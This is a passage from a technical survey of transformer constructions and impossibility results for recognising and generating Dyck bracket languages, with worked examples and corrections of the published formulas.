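To find the partner of a close bracket, a recogniser must search with the previous depth, d_(i-1), but position i holds d_i. The previous depth is d_i − 1 if position i holds an open bracket and d_i + 1 if it holds a close bracket. Yao and colleagues compute the codes for both values, using the same normalisation as before, and select one with the openness bit. They subtract 1 from the sine and cosine of the unwanted code and apply a ReLU, which returns zero because neither number can exceed 1. The printed formula for the cosine mistakenly repeats a sine.

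If a `]` follows `([]{()` at position 7, the head retrieves the `{` at position 4, and the feed-forward block compares its code, 11, with the code of `]`, 10. It does this with a gate that Yao and colleagues call SAME, which should return 1 if two codes are identical and 0 otherwise. For a single pair of bits x and y, the expression

(x OR NOT y) AND (NOT x OR y)

is 1 exactly when the bits are equal. ReLUs can compute each of these operations. For example, the AND of m bits is ReLU(x_1 + … + x_m − m + 1). Two codes are identical only if all their bits agree, so the gate has to join the results for the separate bits with AND. The printed formula joins them with OR, which would accept `{` and `]` as a pair because their first bits agree.

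The published formulas are also inconsistent about the weight of the openness bit in the recogniser. The query vector multiplies the bit by 1, but the score below it contains 2·o_j, as in the generator. The score stated for the correct bracket, 20D² + 2 + j/n, also requires a weight of 2. Hard attention selects the correct bracket with either weight, but the weight changes its lead over closing brackets at the right depth. For the `]` at position 7, with n = 7, the matching bracket at position 4 leads the `)` at position 6 by 1.71 with a weight of 2 and by 0.71 with a weight of 1. In `([][]...[])`, where the last bracket matches the first, the lead is 1 + 2/n with a weight of 2 but only 2/n with a weight of 1.

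The complete recogniser has three layers. The first computes the depth and marks negative or excessive depths as errors. The second matches each close bracket with the nearest unmatched open bracket and compares their types. In the third, the last position attends to the whole string to detect any error. Hard attention can pick out a single error in a string of any length, whereas averaging over all n positions would shrink its signal to 1/n.

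Yao and colleagues take this third layer from their (D+1)-layer recogniser, which also requires a bit at every bracket to show that its partner has been found. Under a causal mask, an open bracket cannot attend to a later close bracket, so the second layer cannot set its bit. Yao and colleagues do not discuss this problem in the proof, but checking the depth at the last position solves it. If no prefix has a negative depth, every close bracket has the right type, and the final depth is 0, then every open bracket has been closed correctly.

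### Finding the bracket without position codes

The head needs position numbers only to prefer the latest of several candidates. Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, show that a causal transformer can compute a substitute for these numbers from the start token. Their generator has three layers, and its width grows with log k, as in Yao and colleagues' network. They contrast it with Wen and colleagues' two-layer network, which also works without position numbers but has a width that grows with k²D².

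In the first layer, every position gives the start token an attention score of a and every other token a score of 0. With i brackets after the start token, the weight on the start token is exp(a)/(exp(a) + i), and the brackets share the remaining i/(exp(a) + i). The network stores these two numbers and normalises them by their root mean square. This places them on a circle at the angle

φ(i) = arctan( i / exp(a) )

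which increases steadily with i. The second layer repeats the calculation with a value of +1 for open brackets and −1 for close brackets, so the depth d_i replaces i and the angle becomes θ(d) = arctan(d/exp(a)). The formula contains neither D nor n.

In the third layer, the score of position j from position i is

C₂ · ( C₁ · T_ij − sin(φ(i) − φ(j)) )

where C₁ and C₂ are large constants. For an open bracket, T_ij is the cosine of the difference between the two depth angles, so it equals 1 if the depths agree. A close bracket gets 2 less than this cosine. The start token always gets 1, whatever the depth at i. It therefore ties with the open brackets at the right depth, and the sine, which is smaller for later positions, decides between them. The start token wins only if there is no such bracket.

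At the last position of `([]{()`, with a = 0, the sine term is −0.080 for position 4, −0.294 for position 2 and −0.986 for the start token. All three have T = 1, so position 4 scores highest of the three. The main competitor at a different depth is the `(` at position 5, with T = 0.990. The proof requires C₁ to be large enough that any difference in depth lowers the score by more than 1, the most that the sine term can contribute. For depths 2 and 3, C₁ therefore has to be about 100.

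This requirement becomes harder to satisfy as depth increases. With a = 0, the cosine for depths d and d + 1 is only about 1/(2d⁴) below 1, so no single value of C₁ works for all depths. Hayakawa and Sato state their theorem for Dyck-k without a depth limit, but their proof needs a C₁ chosen for some maximum depth. Similarly, C₂ has to grow at least as n² with length, because near position n the sine terms of two brackets two positions apart differ by about 2/n², compared with 2/n for Yao and colleagues' position numbers. Setting exp(a) close to n in the first layer restores a difference of the order of 1/n, but then the weights again depend on a maximum length. Hayakawa and Sato assume unlimited-precision real numbers and acknowledge that floating-point formats might not support some of the large values.

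They also treat the softmax as hard attention for simplicity, noting that in practice the correct token only needs more than two thirds of the weight. This threshold suits their type codes, which consist of +1s and −1s, with zeros for the start token. If the correct bracket has more than two thirds of the weight, every entry of the mixture has the right sign and is more than 1/3 away from zero. If the start token has more than two thirds, every entry is less than 1/3 away from zero. A feed-forward block can therefore tell the two cases apart.

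Their notion of generation is stricter than the threshold criterion because it requires the network to come arbitrarily close to a specified probability distribution, with chosen probabilities for opening each type of bracket, closing the current one and ending the string. The output layer takes the dot product of the retrieved type code with the code of each close bracket, which is largest only when the codes are identical, and strongly reduces the scores of the brackets that don't match. Increasing one constant then brings the network's distribution as close as desired to the specified one in total variation distance (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities).

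The recogniser has five layers. The first three compute the position angle, the angle for d_i and the angle for d_i + 1, one per layer, because each layer has only one attention head and one normalisation. A close bracket uses the angle for d_i + 1 as its query. The fourth layer finds its partner and subtracts the retrieved type code from the close bracket's own. Any difference produces a negative number. A close bracket with nothing left to close retrieves the start token, whose zeros match no type, so it also produces a negative number. An additional term in the attention score makes open brackets attend to the start token, since they have nothing to check. The generator has to omit this term because its open brackets must retrieve themselves.

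In the fifth layer, attention stays on the start token unless some position holds a negative number. The output is zero for a valid string and at least sin θ(1)/√2 for an invalid one, a bound that equals 0.5 when a = 0. If the attention is sharp enough, this margin does not shrink with string length, whereas the two-layer recogniser for Dyck-1 had to distinguish zero from values as small as 1/n². Up to n valid positions compete with the start token for attention, so the sharpness in this layer has to grow with log n.

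Hayakawa and Sato also show how a transformer can work without a start token. If the first two brackets of a string differ, and the token vectors can be mapped to distinct vectors of equal length, one transformer block can produce a signal that marks the first position. They use this to construct a seven-layer network that generates the strings whose first two tokens differ, and a nine-layer network that recognises Dyck-k with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

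Hayakawa and Sato tested whether trained networks need position codes by training transformers to predict the next token in Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 tokens. They compared four versions, with and without position codes and with and without a start token, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They measured how much of the probability assigned to close brackets went to the correct type. Versions with position codes did better on strings of the training length but lost much of their accuracy on strings of 701 to 840 tokens, while versions without them lost only a little. The start token made no noticeable difference, which fits the proof that a network can create its own signal.

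These results support the claim that position codes are unnecessary, at least for strings up to 20% longer than those in training. Hayakawa and Sato measured only the predictions, so we can't tell from these results whether the trained networks compute the angles φ and θ. The measure also doesn't count any probability that a model assigns to ending the string too early.

They also tested whether their unusual placement of layer normalisation, inside the feed-forward block, harms ordinary language modelling. They trained one 124-million-parameter model for each placement on two collections of English text. On WikiText-103, their version had a perplexity of 19.17 (lower is better), compared with 19.11 and 19.44 for the two common placements and 21.25 without normalisation. On OpenWebText, its perplexity was 21.32, slightly worse than the 20.82 and 20.83 of the common placements but better than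 the 22.72 without normalisation.

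## Proofs: cancelling matched pairs instead of tracking depth

One can check a bracket string without tracking depth by repeatedly crossing out every adjacent `()`, `[]` or `{}`, ignoring the gaps left by earlier rounds. If the string is correct, every bracket is eventually crossed out. Yao and colleagues built their recogniser for Dyck-(k,D) on this procedure, with one layer for each round. Wen and colleagues do all the cancelling in one step by adding up vectors in which an open bracket and its partner have opposite signs. Their network still labels each bracket with its depth and uses the current depth to read the top of the stack from the sum. However, unlike the two-layer generator, neither design uses an attention head to search for a bracket by its depth.

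### Crossing out pairs, one layer at a time

In the network with D+1 layers, each position stores its bracket type, a bit o_i that marks whether the bracket is open or close, its position number, and two bits that can change from layer to layer. The match bit m_i becomes 1 when the bracket has been matched with its partner, and the error bit e_i becomes 1 when it has been compared with one of the wrong type. The start token counts as an open bracket and the end token as a close bracket. Numbering positions from 0 at the start token to n at the end token gives n = 9 for the string `([]{()})`.

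Each of the first D layers has three hard-attention heads. One copies the position's own vector. The left head attends only to earlier positions and gives position j the score j/n − m_j. The right head attends only to later positions and uses the score 1 − j/n − m_j. The m_j term lowers a matched bracket's score by 1, which is more than any difference in the position terms, so an unmatched bracket always outscores a matched one. Among unmatched brackets, the nearest has the highest score. The masks have to exclude the position itself, because an unmatched bracket would otherwise be its own nearest unmatched neighbour.

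These are the scores that the left head gives in the second layer when it searches from the `}` at position 7:

| Position j | start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Match bit after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 0.11 | −0.78 | −0.67 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.33 |

The head passes over positions 5 and 6 and returns the `{`.

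The feed-forward block then updates the bits. If l and r are the positions that the left and right heads return, the new match bit is

m_i OR (o_i AND NOT o_r AND same type as r) OR (NOT o_i AND o_l AND same type as l)

An open bracket is therefore matched if the nearest unmatched bracket to its right is a close bracket of the same type, and a close bracket is matched if the nearest unmatched bracket to its left is an open bracket of the same type. If the two brackets face each other but differ in type, the block sets the error bit. If both are open or both are closed, the bracket stays unmatched until at least the next layer. Both brackets in a pair always get the same result in the same layer, because if r is the nearest unmatched position to the right of l, then l is the nearest to the left of r.

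For `([]{()})` with D = 3, the match bits develop as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` | `}` | `)` |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In layer 1, every bracket attends to its immediate neighbours, so `[]` and the inner `()` cancel. The curly brackets are then neighbours and cancel in layer 2, and the outer round brackets cancel in layer 3.

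The layer in which a pair cancels depends on how many levels of nesting the pair contains, including itself, and not on its depth. The open brackets at positions 2 and 4 both have depth 2, but one cancels in layer 1 and the other in layer 2. A pair with one level has nothing inside it, so it cancels in layer 1. A pair with h levels contains only pairs with fewer levels, so after h − 1 layers nothing unmatched separates its two brackets, and they cancel in layer h. A string of depth at most D has no pair with more than D levels, so D layers are enough.

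Layer D+1 gives every position the score e_i + 1 − m_i, which is 0 for a matched bracket, 1 for an unmatched one and 2 for an error. The last position copies the bits (e, m) from the highest-scoring position and accepts the string only if they are (0, 1). If every bracket is matched, all positions tie, and it doesn't matter which one the head copies.

### A mismatch, and two repairs

Replacing the `}` at position 7 with `]` gives `([]{()])`. Layer 1 runs as before. In layer 2, the `{` at position 4 and the `]` at position 7 are neighbours with different types, so both set their error bits. They never cancel, so they stay between the outer round brackets. In layer 3, position 1 finds the `{` and position 8 finds the `]`, so neither changes. The final scores are 2 at positions 4 and 7 and 1 at positions 1 and 8. The last position copies (1, 0) and rejects the string.

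The network enforces the depth limit by having only enough layers for D rounds of matching. With D = 3, the correctly nested `([{()}])` would need a fourth round, so its outer pair is still unmatched when the final check begins, and the last position copies (0, 0).

As printed, however, the construction rejects some valid strings, because its formula for the error bit does not check whether a bracket has already been matched. In `([])`, the square brackets cancel in layer 1, but in layer 2 the `]` attends to the outer `(` and the `[` attends to the outer `)`. Both comparisons fail, so the formula produces two errors. In the longer example above, it would also produce false errors at positions 3, 5 and 6. The fix is to let only unmatched brackets set an error bit, as the table above assumes.

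The second problem is that the start and end tokens, if they share a type code, cancel each other one layer after the last pair of brackets. In a string that reaches depth D, this is one layer too late, so they are still unmatched at the final check. Setting their match bits to 1 just before the check fixes this. Both mistakes are easy to fix, and the theorem still holds.

The error bit is unnecessary for deciding whether a string is correctly nested. A mismatched bracket can never cancel, so its match bit stays at 0 and the final check rejects the string. If all match bits are 1, the network has removed every bracket by cancelling adjacent pairs of the same type, which is possible only if the string is correctly nested. The error bit does show where a mismatch is, which the match bits alone may not, since a bracket can remain unmatched only because it encloses a mismatch.

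Yang and colleagues' version has no error bit. They first treat one bracket type with a maximum depth of 2. Each position has an "active bit", the inverse of the match bit, which starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the bracket is matched. On `(())(()())`, the first step compares immediate neighbours and removes the three inner pairs, leaving `()()`, which the second step removes. The network accepts if no position is still active.

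They call the inner pairs "depth-one matches" because they count rounds of cancelling from the inside, though the brackets that open these pairs have depth 2 in the usual sense. For k bracket types and a maximum depth of D, they number the brackets from −k to k, where the sign shows whether a bracket opens or closes and the absolute value shows its type, and they repeat the second step D times.

Their printed score for the second step is j/n − (a_j − 1), where a_j is the active bit, but the a_j − 1 term should be added, not subtracted. In `(())`, a search to the left from position 4 would give the three earlier positions scores of 0.25, 1.5 and 1.75 and return the `)` at position 3, which is already matched. The corrected score, j/n + a_j − 1, equals Yao and colleagues' j/n − m_j. It gives 0.25, −0.5 and −0.25, so the search returns the `(` at position 1. The search to the right also needs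 the position term reversed.

### Why this design suits recognition

The right head reads brackets that come later in the string. This works for recognition, where the whole string is available, but a language model with a causal mask cannot have such a head. Yao and colleagues solve this by appending a special generation token to the prefix and letting all positions in the prefix attend in both directions. The model makes its prediction from the generation token after D layers.

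On `([]{()`, this token's left head returns the `)` at position 6 in layer 1. By layer 2 the pair at positions 5 and 6 has cancelled, so the head returns the `{` at position 4. In general, the head returns close brackets until all the closed pairs after the top bracket of the stack have cancelled, and the first open bracket it returns is that top bracket. At depth d ≥ 1, those pairs can nest at most D − d levels deep, so the head returns the top bracket by layer D − d + 1, which is at most D.

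Each new bracket can change the match bits of earlier positions, so the network has to process the whole prefix again for every prediction, whereas a causal network can keep its earlier vectors. The generator also needs the current depth so that it can stop opening brackets at the limit, but the printed formulas never advance the depth counter. They advance it only when the generation token and an open bracket have the same type code, which can't happen because the generation token's code contains a bit that marks it as special.

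### Cancelling by addition

Wen and colleagues cancel matched pairs using two layers with a causal mask. The first layer represents each bracket by only its type and depth, and they call such a layer minimal. The counting layer of the two-layer generator would also be minimal if it dropped the position number. Attention in the second layer can be uniform.

The second layer assigns a separate direction b(t, d) to each bracket type t and each depth d from 1 to D, and these kD directions are at right angles to one another. An open bracket of type t at depth d has the value +b(t, d). Its partner has depth d − 1 and the value −b(t, d). The start token has the value zero. For the prefix `([]{()`, the values are:

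| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Value | +b(round, 1) | +b(square, 2) | −b(square, 2) | +b(curly, 2) | +b(round, 3) | −b(round, 3) |

Positions 2 and 3 cancel, as do positions 5 and 6. This leaves b(round, 1) + b(curly, 2), which represents the whole stack, `({`, as one vector. The depth labels preserve the order, since the stack `{(` would give b(curly, 1) + b(round, 2). Without them, the sum would contain only a count for each bracket type, which is not enough to process Dyck-k.

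Uniform attention returns the average, so the next step receives this sum divided by 7, the number of visible positions. Layer normalisation removes the divisor by scaling the vector to length 1, which gives each of the two remaining directions a strength of 1/√2. It also subtracts the mean, but this has no effect because Wen and colleagues choose directions whose entries sum to zero. At depth 0 the sum is the zero vector, which the normalisation has to leave unchanged.

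The feed-forward network still has to pick out the top of the stack. If the last token is an open bracket, that bracket is the top, and its label is available in the residual stream. If it is a close bracket, its label gives the current depth, here 2, and the network needs the type stored at that depth. Suppose x(t, d) is the strength of the direction b(t, d), and g_d is a bit that is 1 if the current depth is d. The expression

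ReLU( x(t, d) + g_d − 1 )

is then zero at every depth except the current one, where it returns x(t, d). Adding the results over all depths gives 1/√2 for curly brackets in the example and zero for the other types. Under uniform attention, this step needs only kD units, provided that the network keeps the stack vector and the label in separate cells.

Wen and colleagues' own network must also handle less convenient attention patterns. Four layers extract the type and depth of the last token and, after a close bracket, the type of the top of the stack. Two more layers turn these into the next-token prediction. The width is on the order of k²D², which is 6,400 for k = 8 and D = 10, before any constant factor. Wen and colleagues say this can probably be improved.

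The size of the feed-forward network does not depend on the length of the string, because the normalised vector can take only as many values as there are stacks (40 for k = 3 and D = 3), and the distances between these values do not change as the prefix grows. Attention does not have to become sharper with length either, whereas it does when a network retrieves a single bracket. However, cancelling pairs is more sensitive to small numerical errors. If 5,000 pairs of the same type and depth have been closed, one other bracket is still open, and the two values in each pair differ in length by 0.02%, the leftovers add up to a vector as long as the open bracket's value.

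The sum is also less informative about invalid strings. The values for `([)(])` are b(round, 1), b(square, 2), −b(round, 2), b(round, 2), −b(square, 2) and −b(round, 1), which add up to zero even though the string is invalid. This is harmless in a generator, but a recogniser using the same sums would have to check every prefix.

### The balance condition

Uniform attention is only one of many patterns that work. The general requirement, which Wen and colleagues call the balance condition, is that a matched pair contributes nothing in total to the attention output. Let x be an open bracket, y its partner and q the close bracket at the position that attends. With s for the attention scores, e for the labels and V for the value map followed by mean subtraction, the pair cancels if

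exp(s(q, x)) · V e(x) + exp(s(q, y)) · V e(y) = 0

The softmax denominator is the same for both terms, so it can be left out. The two values must point in opposite directions, and the bracket with the shorter value must get proportionally more attention. Taking lengths and then logarithms gives

s(q, x) − s(q, y) = ln( |V e(y)| / |V e(x)| )

The right-hand side does not contain q. The difference between the two scores must therefore be the same for any other close bracket q′, and this is the form in which Wen and colleagues state the condition:

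(e(x) − e(y))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(q) − e(q′)) = 0

W_K and W_Q are the second layer's key and query weights. The equation must hold for every type of pair at every depth, and for all close brackets q and q′, whatever their types and depths.

Suppose one close bracket gives a `[` a weight of 0.2 and its matching `]` a weight of 0.1. Another close bracket may give them 0.02 and 0.01, but not 0.02 and 0.02. The value of `]` is then −2 times that of `[`, so the pair cancels in both allowed cases. The condition fixes only this ratio within each pair. It doesn't restrict how attention is divided between pairs, or the attention from open brackets.

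In slides on the paper, Wen and colleagues summarise the intuition as "embeddings for matching pairs of brackets should cancel out". Only the pair's contribution to the attention output has to cancel, not the labels themselves. If W_K or W_Q is zero, attention is uniform and the equation holds for any labels. The equation restricts only the attention scores, so a network can satisfy it and still predict badly if its values do not cancel or its feed-forward block processes the result incorrectly.

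The condition is sufficient in the sense that suitable values and a suitable feed-forward network exist. Wen and colleagues prove this for linearly independent labels, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Their construction gives the open bracket of each pair the value b(t, d) and its partner the value −exp(s(q, x) − s(q, y)) · b(t, d), which makes up for the unequal attention the two brackets receive. The balance condition ensures that the exponent is a fixed number for each pair.

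### Why balance is necessary

The proof in the other direction works by inserting matched pairs into a prefix and checking what happens to the prediction. It resembles the pumping lemma, the result that any long enough string in a regular language has a part that can be repeated with the resulting string still in the language.

1. Take a prefix that ends in a close bracket, with at least one bracket still open. The correct next close bracket then depends on an earlier token. The prefix should also contain brackets of all depths, so that there is a place in it for a pair at any depth.
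2. Insert β copies of the same matched pair. The stack at the end is unchanged, and so is the correct prediction.
3. The labels contain no positions, so every copy adds the same vector S to the attention output, apart from the softmax denominator. If the original brackets contribute v, the total is v + βS.
4. Suppose S is not zero. As β grows, normalisation brings the total ever closer to S divided by its length, whatever v was. The network's output then depends only on the inserted pair and the last token.
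5. Two prefixes that differ only in the type of the top of the stack therefore end up with the same output, although they require different predictions. A network that is optimal at every length cannot do this, so S must be zero.

Suppose the two prefixes contribute vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and S has length 0.01 and is at right angles to both. The normalised outputs are 1.41 apart without insertions, but only 0.014 apart after 10,000 insertions. The difference keeps shrinking as more insertions are added, and the feed-forward network would have to magnify it. The network cannot do so without limit because its output changes continuously with its input.

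Each step relies on an assumption. The first layer must be minimal, because otherwise the copies may not add the same vector. Every bracket must have a nonzero value after mean subtraction, since a pair with two zero values cancels whatever the scores are. The loss must be the squared error, and the network must minimise it for strings of every length. Wen and colleagues avoid the usual cross-entropy loss because illegal tokens have a probability of exactly zero, so the loss reaches its minimum only with infinite weights.

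Layer normalisation must also divide by the vector's true length. Even in a perfectly balanced network, a lower limit on the divisor would cause the same problem on long strings as the small constant does for the depth code.

Wen and colleagues argue that assuming a minimal first layer does not weaken their results, because a richer first layer can only add solutions. This is true of their claim that many different attention patterns can solve the task, but not of their claim that balance is necessary. The two-layer generator that matches depths gives `[` and `]` the same type code, so their values do not cancel. It avoids interference by giving matched brackets almost no attention weight, which requires the position numbers that a minimal first layer discards.

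No training run reaches the exact optimum at every length, so a second theorem allows small errors. If the network is close enough to optimal on strings of length N, the length of S is at most C/N times the size of the attention output on certain short prefixes, where C does not depend on N. Longer strings therefore require better balance, as the example with 5,000 pairs suggests. But to be close enough, the network needs a loss below (q(1 − q)/k²)^N times a small number, where q is the probability that the next bracket opens. With q = 1/2, k = 2 and D = 3, the theorem applies from N = 25, where this bound is already below 10⁻³⁰. The theorem explains why balance should help, but does not guarantee that a trained network is balanced.

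### Why the averages need a start token

Without position codes, a network cannot distinguish the strings `(`, `((` and `(((`. Attention weights sum to 1, and an average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every position in all three strings holds the same vector after every layer. The difference matters when D = 3, because another bracket may open after `(` but not after `(((`. Adding a start token removes the ambiguity. If the start token has the value 0 in the first layer and `(` has the value 1, the averages after the three strings are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

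Wen and colleagues give a more general reason, that uniform attention would produce the same output for any prefix p and for p written twice. This is true of a single average taken at the last position, but with two masked layers it can fail for longer prefixes, because positions in the second copy average over more brackets than those in the first and may get different labels. The case p = `(` is enough to show that some reference point is necessary. Hayakawa and Sato avoid this case in their networks without a start token by requiring the first two brackets to differ.

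### What each design stores

After the prefix `([]{()`, the three designs hold different information about the stack `({`:

| | Matching depths | Crossing out pairs | Adding opposite vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | `{` at the last position | match bits of 0 at positions 1 and 4 | b(round, 1) + b(curly, 2) at the last position |
| Layers | 2 | D for generation, D+1 for recognition | 2 |
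| Attention | nearly all on one position | nearly all on one position per head | may be uniform |
| Reads later positions | no | yes | no |
| Numbers per position | order of log k | order of log k | at least kD |

The depth-matching network retrieves only one bracket. Its last position has no record of the `(` underneath, so if a `}` follows, the next position has to search again. In the network that crosses out pairs, the stack is spread over the string as the unmatched open brackets, ordered from bottom to top. Only Wen and colleagues' network gathers all of these brackets at one position, which is why it needs a direction for every combination of type and depth. Even there, the next position adds up the whole prefix again rather than removing a bracket from the previous position's vector as a stack machine would.

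## Impossibility results and what each construction predicts about trained models

Several theorems limit what transformers can do with brackets, though one published limit turned out to be wrong. Each theorem depends on assumptions about depth, attention or precision. The constructions are compatible with the theorems because each construction violates at least one of these assumptions.

### Hard attention and unlimited depth

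Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no transformer with hard attention in every layer recognises Dyck-1. The result holds for any positional encoding, feed-forward function and numerical precision, as long as the numbers of layers and heads do not grow with the length of the string.

The proof fixes a few brackets so that the network attends to them. For one head at one position, with a given query, all positions can be ranked by the highest score each could reach with its most favourable bracket. If a position near the top of this ranking holds that bracket, the head never attends to anything ranked below it, so fixing that one bracket makes the head ignore almost the whole string.

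The hard part is doing this for every head at all n positions while fixing only a small fraction of the string. Hahn fixes brackets at random and applies the Lovász local lemma, which shows that one can avoid many bad events at once if each is unlikely and depends on only a few others. Each vector after the first layer then depends on a limited number of brackets, so Hahn can treat the first layer as part of the input and repeat the argument for the next layer. After the last layer, the output depends on at most c of the unfixed brackets, where c does not grow with n.

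To apply this to Dyck-1, Hahn first makes the first fifth of the string open brackets and the last fifth close brackets. Capturing the heads fixes at most another tenth, so at least half of the string is free. One can fill the free positions to make the string valid, then flip one bracket that does not affect the output. The numbers of open and close brackets then differ, so the string is invalid, but the network gives the same answer.

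The opening run of brackets is necessary because the captured positions could otherwise make the string invalid, for example with a close bracket at position 1. But the run also raises the depth to n/5, which a depth limit forbids. In Dyck-(k,D), any string with D+1 open brackets in a row is invalid, and Hahn notes that his method does not apply to languages in which fixing a few symbols can force rejection. The theorem therefore does not rule out the hard-attention network that crosses out pairs in D+1 layers. It also does not apply to the network that matches depths, because that network's first layer averages over the prefix.

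### Soft attention and the influence of one bracket

Hahn's second result, which concerns soft attention, holds even with a depth limit. If the weights are the same for all input lengths n, and no function in the network magnifies a small change by more than a constant factor, then changing any one bracket except the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most O(1/n).

When attention scores are bounded, softmax gives each position in a long input only a small weight. If all scores lie between −S and S, no position in an input of length n gets more than exp(2S)/n of the weight. For S = 2.5, that limit is about 1.5% at n = 10,000 and 0.15% at n = 100,000. If one input symbol changes, the vector at that position may be very different after the first layer, but the others move by only about 1/n. In the next layer, the last position receives a small share of the large change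 and an average of the small ones, so it also moves by about 1/n.

The prefixes `([][]...[]` and `[[][]...[]` differ in one bracket and never exceed depth 2, yet the first requires `)` to close its outer pair and the second requires `]`. If the vectors at the last position are almost the same, the predictions are too. Hahn shows that the cross-entropy loss on Dyck-2 therefore stays above the optimum by at least

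P₀ · (1 − p) · log 2

as n grows. Here P₀ is a lower bound on the probability that a random prefix ends in a close bracket and still has an open one, 1 − p is the probability that a close bracket follows, and log 2 is the loss from guessing between two types.

This result limits how confident a network can be in its predictions. The network could still always rank the right bracket above the wrong one, for example by giving them probabilities of 0.2501 and 0.2499. It would also satisfy the threshold criterion for generation, which sets no minimum gap between legal and illegal tokens. Hahn explains that proving a comparable limit on accuracy would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

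The constructions avoid the impossibility results by magnifying small differences. This is clearest in the network that adds opposite vectors, because its attention can be uniform. Changing the first bracket of `([][]...[]` moves the average by only √2/(n+1), where n+1 includes the start token, but layer normalisation scales the average to length 1, so the two results are √2 apart. The same applies to Yao and colleagues' generator. Its second layer also breaks the other assumption, because its scores have to grow with the maximum length.

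In practice, the small constant in layer normalisation's denominator limits the magnification. With a constant of 0.00001, the factor is at most 1/√0.00001, or about 316. Hahn's limit therefore applies again for long enough strings if the weights do not depend on length.

### Does depth 2 require growing precision?

Yao and colleagues also published a lower bound for bounded depth. In Theorem 4.3, they state that no hard-attention network can recognise Dyck-(k,2) if the number of bits per number grows more slowly than log n, where n is the input length. Intuitively, a fixed-size vector with so few bits per number cannot give each of the n positions its own code.

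The proof adapts Hahn's method so that the brackets it fixes never force an error in the string. It fixes brackets only in complete blocks such as `()` or `[()]`, which keep the depth at 2 or less. With p bits per number, a layer can produce only a limited number of distinct vectors, so a limited number of blocks should be enough to capture every attention head. The number of blocks grows exponentially with p, but they take up less than 1% of the string if p grows more slowly than log n, where n is the string's length. According to Lemma C.2, each position's vector then depends only on its own symbol, so the network cannot detect an error in the rest of the string.

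Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, give a counterexample to this theorem. They write a program for Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of 2 that translates into a masked hard-attention transformer without position codes, and they say the method extends to Dyck-(k,D). The number of bits does not grow with n. They report that a co-author of the earlier paper has acknowledged that Lemma C.2 is false, so the log n bound does not stand.

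The two papers make nearly the same assumptions. Both allow masks in either direction, and Yao and colleagues claim their bound for every position code, including none at all. The only relevant difference is that Yang, Chiang and Angluin break ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost position, whereas Yao and colleagues define hard attention without a tie rule.

For example, suppose a head gives every earlier position the same score and attends to the rightmost one, so that each position copies its left neighbour. Making every vector depend only on its own symbol would require fixing nearly the whole string, far more than the lemma permits. The lemma's proof ranks the possible vectors by score and breaks ties between them arbitrarily, and this step seems not to account for such heads. A version of the bound might hold if different vectors could never tie, but the theorem does not assume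 this.

With the same tie rule, the program can cross out pairs without position numbers. It gives all unmatched brackets on one side the same score, and the rule selects the nearest. The published networks that use i/n still need about log n bits to store it, but this requirement comes from encoding position that way.

### What masked hard attention can recognise

Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove a more general result that explains the counterexample. Masked hard attention without position codes recognises exactly the star-free languages, which can be built from finite sets of strings by union, concatenation and complement, without the unlimited repetition operator of regular expressions.

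Dyck-(1,1), the set of strings such as `()()()`, can be defined by exclusion, without using repetition. It contains all strings that do not begin with `)`, do not end with `(` and contain neither `((` nor `))`.

For larger depths, an equivalent test is easier to use. A regular language is star-free if its smallest finite-state machine, when it reads the same string over and over, never cycles through two or more states. The machine for Dyck-(k,D) passes this test:

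- If the repeated string has unequal numbers of open and close brackets, the depth eventually leaves the permitted range and the machine stays in its failure state.
- If the numbers are equal, each repetition removes as many brackets from the stack as it adds. Unless the machine fails, the stack is the same after every repetition.

A machine that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s fails the test because repeatedly reading `1` makes it alternate between two states. Unbounded Dyck-1 isn't regular, so it isn't star-free, which is consistent with Hahn's theorem.

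A causal hard-attention network, whose heads look only to the left, can recognise any star-free language if it gives its answer at the last position. It can therefore recognise Dyck-(k,D), but this does not guarantee that D+1 layers are enough.

### Position codes, start tokens and masks

A negative result by Bhattamishra and colleagues seems to conflict with the later networks without position codes. According to Yao and colleagues, Bhattamishra's group proved that soft attention with a causal mask and no position code can process Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2. Yang, Chiang and Angluin instead describe an argument about Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of 2, written here as Dyck-(1,2).

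The two descriptions are not equivalent. The second relies on the fact that a network with neither a start token nor a position code cannot distinguish `(` from `((`, so it cannot enforce a depth limit. In unbounded Dyck-2, the same next tokens are legal after both prefixes, so this argument does not show that the network fails. Yao and colleagues cite a negative result for Dyck-2 without giving the further reason it needs.

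For the bounded language, the start token explains the difference, since the main constructions in Hayakawa and Sato and in Wen et al. both use one. Layer normalisation cannot replace the start token, because it processes each position separately and gives identical outputs for identical vectors. It becomes useful only after the start token or a position code has made the vectors differ.

For hard attention, Yang, Chiang and Angluin instead use strict masks, which prevent a position from attending to itself. With the usual masks, which allow self-attention, a hard-attention network without position codes cannot detect whether a symbol occurs once or several times in a row. It must therefore give `()` and `(()` the same answer, so it recognises no bounded Dyck language. A start token does not help, because hard attention copies from one position and does not measure how much of the prefix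 is open brackets.

### Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 in C-RASP

The counting language C-RASP has different limits. Altabaa and colleagues compare C-RASP with the star-free languages and two classes of Boolean circuits with a fixed number of layers. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and TC⁰ circuits can also test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

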